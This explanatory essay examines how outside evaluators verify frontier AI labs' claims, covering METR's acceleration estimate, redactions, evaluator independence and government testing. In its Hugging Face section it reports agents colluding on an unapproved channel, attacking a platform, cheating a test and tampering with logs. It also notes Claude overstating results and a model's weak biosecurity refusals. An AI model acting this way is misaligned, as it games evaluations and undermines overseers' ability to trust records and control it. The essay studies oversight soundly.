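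Suppose a project's time is split evenly between writing code and waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast but doesn't shorten the waiting, the project will take 54% as long as before, making it about 1.8 times as fast. The staff could therefore be right about their own work even if METR is right about the company.

"Productivity" is also ambiguous. People may do the same work faster, or use AI for extra work that was not worth doing before and adds little value. In a 2026 survey, METR asked about speed and value separately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized Anthropic for being unclear about this when it mentioned a fourfold gain in its system card for Mythos Preview. On one reading, AI was as valuable to the company as if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour. If that were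 true, the post's author would have expected powerful AI much sooner.

METR gave reasons why its own estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its recent pace look faster by comparison. But some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index had sometimes understated how much models' real-world effects were growing.

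METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of computing power or data. It found no significant obstacle but was not confident in that conclusion, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. This suggests a shorter visit could have produced a different answer.

The result surprised METR, which makes it more convincing. Its staff had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because progress tends to get harder and depends on ever more computing power. After seeing the data, most of the people on the project believed it was happening, though some disagreement remained. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. thezvi had long believed the labs' warnings about this, and was mainly surprised that others were surprised.

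### What did Anthropic redact?

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible obstacles. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms were stricter than those for another METR team, which received employee-level access in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

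The benchmark index quoted in news reports was therefore only part of METR's case. thezvi infers that the private case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. In its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR said this left the public relying on its judgement far more than is ideal.

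Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that sharing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

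This is a reasonable argument against publishing everything. If the full report explained how to double a lab's pace, competitors would read it. However, Anthropic's commercial interests favour the same redactions as its safety argument, so outsiders can't tell how many redactions safety alone would have required. The argument is also weaker against sharing the evidence confidentially with a second evaluator or a government.

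Redactions have mattered much less in some of METR's other work. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic let METR read the complete report, so it could judge whether the cuts in the public version were reasonable. Because METR states how much the redactions matter, readers can at least see that the November assessment is unusually hard to check.

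### Do Anthropic's risk reports understate the danger?

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR also reviewed this claim and did not think the report adequately supported it.

Anthropic's argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and cited its earlier research showing that people's answers to such questions are badly calibrated. Even if all 16 people in a random sample agreed, about a fifth of all staff could still plausibly disagree. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that AI could greatly speed up research, and so create danger, well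 before it could do all the research itself.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field, so the conclusion was probably right even though Anthropic argued for it poorly. METR also updated its review to reflect the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so the outside check seems to have improved the report.

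In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to a security blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One reason was that models had become too capable for the best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not yet doubled its speed.

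METR read the public report, a private version of it and other unpublished data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Anthropic's August statement and METR's November estimate use different baselines, so they don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared it with an earlier period in which staff already had some AI help. METR's estimate was also for October, whereas the August report covered the period up to 15 July, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But METR's criticism was about the acceleration at the time of the report, so the later date does not fully explain the difference.

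The size of the acceleration matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' November assessment and thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

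These reviews suggest that labs can understate what their models can do as well as overstate it. Within a few months, Anthropic published a productivity figure that an outsider doubted and a risk report that METR thought understated the acceleration. Self-interest could explain both, but a critic who thinks so can't simply discount every claim about a model's power, because the truth will sometimes be more alarming than what the lab has published.

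METR's finding doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. METR's own staff had underestimated the acceleration too, and thezvi credited the August report with disclosing alarming information that Anthropic could have kept quiet.

### The espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. It said AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people making only a few key decisions in each attack. Anthropic had closed the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

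Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report gave them too little to check. Companies that describe an attack often publish technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers and digital fingerprints of their files, so others can search their own records for the same attackers. The report contained no such traces and did not name the victims.

Even with those traces, outsiders would struggle to check how much of the work AI did. A victim might find that commands had arrived too quickly for a person to type, but that wouldn't prove AI was involved, because attackers have used automated tools for decades. Only the attackers' exchanges with Claude would show who decided what to do next, and Anthropic held those. The percentage also depends on what counts as work. If AI carries out 90% of the steps but a person chooses the targets and decides when to proceed, the person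 may still supply most of the judgement.

Anthropic also corrected its account after publication. It first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. An expert might have found the first figure implausible, but nobody outside the company had the records to work out the right one.

Anthropic also admitted that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details that didn't work, which makes its account look less like an advertisement. The company may have had good reasons to withhold details, such as an ongoing investigation or promises to victims. The account may well be accurate, but it is much weaker evidence than a report that other security teams could check against their own records.

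### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Hugging Face had its own records of what had happened on its systems, so it could have contradicted OpenAI if OpenAI had denied the attack or understated the damage. But a victim's records can't show why the agents attacked or how they organised themselves. That evidence was in the agents' messages and written reasoning, which OpenAI held.

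OpenAI let three outsiders examine this evidence. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt, a METR contractor, spent six days at the company. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring their test.

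Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. Future investigations will depend on logs that the agents under investigation may have tried to change.

At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. Hugging Face could not have known about an agent that did nothing to it.

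OpenAI redacted much less than Anthropic did. Wijk and colleagues said that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also released its own technical report at about the same time, so readers could compare the two accounts.

The investigation was still narrow. OpenAI limited it to 7 to 13 July, so the investigators could not say much about what happened before or after. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). If all three investigators had spent eight hours a day reading, they would have had about seven seconds for each message. They must have relied on samples, searches or help from AI.

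In the same online discussion, a reader criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes.

METR itself thought finding the underlying causes would take much more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also test what happens when parts of the training data are left out. Investigators can learn what the agents did and what reasons they gave from six days with the agents' messages, but not why training produced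 agents that behave this way.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, according to the companies' joint statement, most of which appears in Greek translation in Dnews' *OpenAI και Anthropic προειδοποιούν*. The translated text describes the affected methods only in general terms. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reports that the companies are not publishing how they made the discoveries or exactly when.

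Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little immediate risk.

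*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains how outsiders can check such findings. The HAWK attack is very easy to verify because anyone can run it against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether the code recovers the keys and signs chosen messages. The AES result is harder because it only speeds up an attack. A computer-checked proof can help, but human experts often still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

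Outsiders can't run either kind of check on the December findings. In principle, a lab could show that it had broken a code without revealing its method, by recovering a secret key that an outsider had created. But this works only if the attack is complete and practical to run. A weakness that cuts an attack from a billion years of computing to a million would be a major discovery, but nobody could demonstrate it this way. A public demonstration would also tell attackers which code to study.

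The US government's reaction gives the labs' claims some support. The National Security Agency (NSA) warned that recent discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. The NSA has the expertise to judge such findings, but the public doesn't know whether it reproduced the results or relied on the labs' account. *The New York Times* reported that the agency had asked both labs to suspend their cryptography research, which suggests it didn't consider the findings trivial. The agency did not immediately respond when AFP asked about this.

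Similar discoveries reported by two rival labs are better evidence than a report from one, but only if the labs worked separately. The two labs agreed on a joint statement, and outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weakness or whether news of one discovery led to the other. In the same week, Apple, Google and other large companies called for faster upgrades, but they were concerned about future quantum computers, so their call doesn't confirm what the AI labs found.

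The labs' own behaviour will be easier to check. Both said they would move their systems to new cryptographic standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. The new standards rely on different mathematics and, according to the labs, don't have the same weaknesses. Anyone who connects to a company's website can see which method it uses to set up the connection, so outsiders can check whether the labs have upgraded at least their public systems. An expensive early upgrade would suggest that the labs believe their own warning.

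### What can readers infer from someone else's summary?

A trustworthy evaluator can give readers good reason to believe a conclusion even if the evidence stays private. But as METR itself pointed out, readers who can't see the evidence will find it hard to combine that conclusion with what they already know.

Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that AI has greatly accelerated a lab's research. Public benchmarks favour that conclusion by 4 to 1, and separate private evidence favours it by 3 to 1. The evaluator ends up with odds of 12 to 1, or a probability of 92%. A reader who has already seen the benchmarks starts at 4 to 1, or 80%. If the reader treats the evaluator's conclusion as entirely new evidence, they count the benchmarks twice and reach 48 to 1, or 98%. To avoid this, the reader needs to know how much of the evaluator's confidence came from the private evidence.

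An evaluator can also vouch only for what it could examine. METR could judge the data Anthropic showed it, and the investigators at OpenAI could judge the week OpenAI had chosen. There is no sign that either company hid anything that would have changed the conclusions, but a short investigation might not find one.

Readers should also be at least as uncertain as the evaluator. News reports led with the finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, but METR considered 1.3 times and 3 times realistic possibilities. A year would bring less than four months of extra progress at 1.3 times but two extra years at 3 times, which would leave governments far less time to respond.

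How much private evidence people need to see depends on the decision. Quantum computers will eventually force organisations to replace vulnerable cryptography anyway, so it is sensible for them to start sooner in response to the labs' warning, even if they can't verify it. A government considering limits on AI research has more reason to demand the evidence, since limits could be very harmful if the acceleration is small, and doing nothing could be very dangerous if it is large. thezvi, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, argues that Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report. If Congress kept the report confidential, legislators could examine the evidence without publishing the roadmap McCandlish fears.

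## How independent are the evaluators?

Every evaluator with deep access to a frontier lab depends on somebody who has an interest in the result. Nonprofits need the labs to keep giving them access, consulting firms want the labs' business, and government testers answer to politicians. Academics who test public models are more independent but have much less access. These ties matter because, as the earlier worked example showed, a tester's agreement with the lab is weak evidence if that tester tends to agree anyway.

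An evaluator can be independent of a lab in some respects but not others. For instance, it may refuse the lab's money but employ people who hope to work there. The table covers five possible sources of pressure on evaluators.

| Evaluator | Money | Personnel | Access | Control over publication | Political direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio | Mostly donors; METR also gets free computing from labs | Some METR staff are close to lab staff | Labs decide, from a few days to employee-like access | Varies from needing the lab's approval to accepting narrow redactions | None known |
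| Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture | Anthropic | Accenture also does other business with Anthropic | Employee-like access promised | Anthropic approves reports from new evaluators | None known |
| CAISSI, the US government's testers | About $10 million a year of public money | No permanent director | Voluntary agreements with five labs | Has stopped publishing its research | Strong |
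| AISI, the British government's testers | Public money, about eight times as much | Draws on the same small pool of experts | Labs decide | Publishes many of its own results | Possible, since it is part of a government |
| Academics using public models | Universities and grants, sometimes labs | Varies | No permission needed | Their own decision | Little |

An evaluator that depends on a lab has a reason to agree with both the lab's warnings and its reassurances, so disagreement deserves more weight. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. For example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion.

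### METR's donors and friends

David Sacks and other critics questioned METR's independence in September 2026 because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The writer Kevin Bass alleged in a post on X, which drew nearly 5 million views, that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic that helped to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic organisations that supported METR. If so, METR's donors would have more to give when Anthropic did well.

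Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* collected some of the evidence but did not verify the accusation. *Forbes* had reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into an unnamed nonprofit in early 2025. The magazine later estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of the company. That would be worth up to $7.7 billion at Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, a large sum even compared with the $10.1 billion in assets on Good Ventures' latest available tax filing.

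Moskovitz said the shares were all in the couple's foundation and brought them no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

There is good evidence that a wealthy couple who fund this network of charities put a large Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. The evidence that money from that stake reached METR is weaker. METR announced $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, but Protos did not trace them to particular donors. The claim that the shares affected METR's findings is an inference, because the article cites no message in which a donor asked METR to change a report and no finding that METR softened.

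METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. According to Protos, METR's conflict policy says that it has never accepted payment for an assessment that identifies a company and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". These limits rule out direct payment by a lab but still allow donations from someone who owns part of one.

METR uses AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power it consumes. In a report quoted by NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR acknowledged that this, along with its work on unreleased models, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some lab employees, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with lab staff. These ties are better documented than the donors'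 influence, because METR reported them itself.

Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist in the world. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, said that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

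Some critics object to the whole network of evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, and found that many shared donors, board members and former employers. Page Hedley, who runs one of them, previously worked at OpenAI and at a charity linked to effective altruism. That movement tries to do the most good with its money and has funded much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil billionaires funded charities that then set up the groups checking BP and Shell.

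The comparison is a good test of public trust, which depends on how an arrangement looks to outsiders. METR's own policy is for staff to ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment. But the comparison doesn't show which way the evaluators are likely to lean. A donor who owns Anthropic shares might want METR to find the company's models safe, while one who gives money because AI might cause a catastrophe might want to hear that the danger is real. Evaluators who chose this career because of that risk may also find evidence of danger easier to believe.

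People who think labs exaggerate therefore have more reason to worry about the evaluators' shared beliefs than about their donors' shareholdings. The November finding about Anthropic's research pace is some evidence against the worry about beliefs, because METR's staff had thought a large acceleration was unlikely.

### Evaluators inside the lab

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, on 18 September 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that Faculty would attack the lab's models to expose flaws, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum share would be $200 million a year, 20 times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre.

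Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, though it says long-term funding should come from a pool or from governments. Accenture is also a customer, and has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Their partnership also promotes Anthropic's products to other businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

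On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that an evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies, or accept any payment that depends on its findings. Accenture would probably fail the first condition. There is no evidence that it fails the second, but a company that wants to keep a large customer has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings even if its payment doesn't depend on them.

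Accenture is a large company with other customers, so it could survive a quarrel with Anthropic more easily than a small testing firm could. The arrangement is also not exclusive. Anthropic said it would work with other evaluators and that Accenture would evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, avoids the problem of payment. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*,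 Anthropic withholds the design because it fears leaks, since the evaluators may also work with other companies, but it may share details that a risk assessment really needs. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. This is a useful protection, since a lab that hid something important would at least risk a public objection.

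Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says that after the review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish.

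A probation period may be sensible for a company opening its systems to outsiders, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic during the review. Anthropic would read SecureBio's assessment of the company before deciding whether SecureBio had earned more access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a lab's systems and the lab's own. According to Clubic, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, whereas bank examiners work for a government that can penalise the bank, and the bank can't ask them to leave.

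### Who decides what evaluators publish?

Anthropic's terms for METR look better than what the labs wanted a few weeks earlier. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators.

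Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

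To keep evaluators from taking trade secrets to a competitor, the negotiators discussed having lab employees watch them at work and barring people embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. But information about how a lab trains its models is often also evidence about risk, so a rule that protects every trade secret would hide some of what evaluators need to report. Staff interviews are also less useful if someone from the company is watching.

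The best evidence that dependence on access affects evaluators' reports comes from METR and Redwood Research. Their investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was planned as a two-day visit to OpenAI but grew to six days over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. They said OpenAI's feedback had led them to edit the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They also said that the risk of discouraging labs from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting and redactions.

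The investigators stood by their findings, and there is no reason to doubt them. But two reports with the same facts can leave journalists and officials with quite different impressions, depending on tone and emphasis. The investigators had a decent motive for softening their tone, since a harsh report might have meant no investigation next time, so the influence would be hard to remove by hiring more honest people.

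### Four days with Astra

Evaluators may have little control over their own schedules. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its launch, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but it then received only four. According to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard for independent evaluations, at least 20 business days are often necessary.

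Other testers have similar problems. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and that he expected this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power". If an evaluator refuses a bad offer, the lab can launch the model anyway, leaving the public without an outside test of it. The law gives evaluators little help. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it.

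SecureBio had more time with a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. That is about three working weeks, which is still short of the standard.

The extra time seems to have been useful. SecureBio tested an early version of the model with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off. In a test, it rarely refused to help people evade biosecurity screening, though earlier models usually had. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time. Customers probably could not have exploited the weakness, because versions with the full safeguards refused throughout. But OpenAI changed its model before release in response to an outsider, which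 is one of the main reasons to test early.

### AEF-1 and its loopholes

AEF-1 is a standard that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Among other conditions, the company must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and the evaluator must have clearly disclosed any relevant conflicts of interest. A checklist covers details such as shares in the company, current employment there and the time available for testing. Several evaluators have adopted the standard, and the public knows about the missing day from SecureBio's AEF-1 disclosure.

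*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 makes evaluations look more independent than they are. AEF-1's employment question covers only whether evaluators "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

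Bak-Coleman reports that one person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's evidence is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks even though the checklist question didn't require it. Another example is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. That report's checklist did not mention his recent job.

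A competitor could also influence an evaluator. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still owns the shares, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose them but doesn't bar it from assessing OpenAI. The standard prohibits control by the company under evaluation but has no equivalent rule for that company's rivals. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

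The checklist also has no specific question about, for example, a sibling's shares or a donor's undisclosed stake in an AI company. It can do little about an evaluator's hope that a favourable report will lead to another invitation. Bak-Coleman blames some of these gaps on AEF-1's failure to draw on older fields. Nearly all of its 39 references are about AI, although medical journals and professional bodies have had rules about conflicts of interest for decades.

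Most of these criticisms are fair, and a question about recent jobs would be easy to add. Some of the gaps are smaller than they look, because AEF-1 also includes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which a conscientious evaluator would take to include a job offer. But a general duty is weak protection against an evaluator who would rather not mention something. Even perfect disclosure doesn't remove a conflict. METR still gets free computing and needs continued access, though it has disclosed both.

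### The American government's testers

Government testers don't need donors or lab contracts, but CAISSI still depends on the labs' cooperation because its testing agreements with them are voluntary. In spring 2026 CAISSI, then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and renegotiated its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public has never seen.

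The centre's mandate gives it an interest in the success of American AI. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) quotes the Commerce Department's announcement of June 2025, when the government dropped "safety" from the centre's name. The centre's tasks included protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. The department also made it the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. An organisation can test models honestly while promoting the companies that make them, but it will sometimes have to put one job ahead of the other. The centre's third and current name includes "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

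Its leadership has changed even more often. In April 2026, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost the director's job after four days. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Raman, who runs the office that oversees the centre, became acting director. Burns's case could raise concerns about industry influence, because the centre hired a director from a lab, and about political interference, because the removal came within a week.

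The restrictions on the centre's public reports reportedly began in June 2026. In August, members of Congress asked why it had suddenly stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and work under two presidential advisers, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor.

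Critics told the Associated Press that the change could lead officials to alter or mute findings that the industry disliked. Others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money, ABC News reported. Both could happen, since officials may listen more to a tester close to the president even if the public hears less from it.

### Why did two governments test Kimi K3?

CAISI did publish one notable report after June. On 23 July it and AISI released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model. Moonshot planned to let anyone download it by the end of the month. The testers compared Kimi K3 with the best American models and with GLM-5.2, an older Chinese open-weight model. The table's American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide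 margin*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on "The Last Ones", out of ten | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The US government had reasons to like this result. It showed American companies ahead of China, and commerce secretary Howard Lutnick promoted it online as evidence of American leadership. The report also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, which helps people who want to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Kratsios, one of the two advisers above, has accused Moonshot of training the model on banned Nvidia chips and copying American models through distillation, according to Business Standard's *Kimi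 K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*.

A motive to publish a result isn't necessarily a motive to falsify it, and there are good reasons to believe this one. ExploitBench is public, so other researchers could repeat that test once Moonshot released the model. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap of 0 to 20 out of 41. The Decoder reports that before the test, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. AISI is not a neutral party, because Britain is an American ally and wants access to American models, but it put its name to the findings and would have little to gain from doing so if they were false.

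The report acknowledges limits to the comparison. The testers estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, while the American models' scores came from a wider range of tasks. They ran only some tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. They switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not see the same gap. Each attempt at the cyber range was limited to 100 million tokens, which would most disadvantage a model that needs more tokens to do the same work. These limits are unlikely to reverse the ranking, but they might change the size of the lead.

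The more serious problem is selective publication. CAISI has also published assessments of DeepSeek and of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, which NIST reported "still lags behind leading U.S. models". Most of its work on unreleased American models stays private. If the centre publishes poor results for Chinese models but withholds alarming results for American ones, its reports could each be accurate but misleading as a whole. AISI is less open to this criticism because it has also published worrying results about American models, including Mythos.

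### Does a sceptical president make CAISSI more believable?

President Trump has been dismissive of warnings about AI, so officials who tell him that an American model is dangerous are giving him unwelcome news. Like the statements against interest discussed earlier, CAISI's confirmation of a danger claim should therefore be more convincing than one from a tester whose superiors wanted it.

Political pressure against warnings makes a warning more informative and silence less so, and the earlier worked example shows how large the effect might be. Suppose CAISSI is reluctant to report danger, so it would publicly confirm 60% of real dangers and only 5% of false ones. A reader who thought the danger was 39% likely to be real after the lab's announcement should raise that to 89% if CAISSI confirmed the claim, slightly higher than the 85% warranted by the independent tester's confirmation. If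 CAISSI said nothing, the reader should lower it only to 21%, compared with 7% if the independent tester failed to confirm the claim.

This helps the labs' defenders less than it seems to, because the administration's interests differ from case to case. It wants American models to look powerful, so it has no reason to dispute a lab's claim to be far ahead of China. Its warnings about Mythos and Fable came during its dispute with Anthropic, so they hardly went against its interests.

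For the argument to hold, CAISI must also publish a confirmation itself. Anthropic, not CAISI, reported CAISI's praise for Fable's safeguards, for example. That safety claim suited both the company and a government that had just lifted the ban. While CAISI says nothing publicly about American models, the labs can choose which of its private judgements to repeat.

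## What would make outside verification more reliable?

Better tests would help only if somebody acts on the results. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), four researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center looked for public evidence that AI companies and governments respond to what outsiders find.

### Do labs act on the findings?

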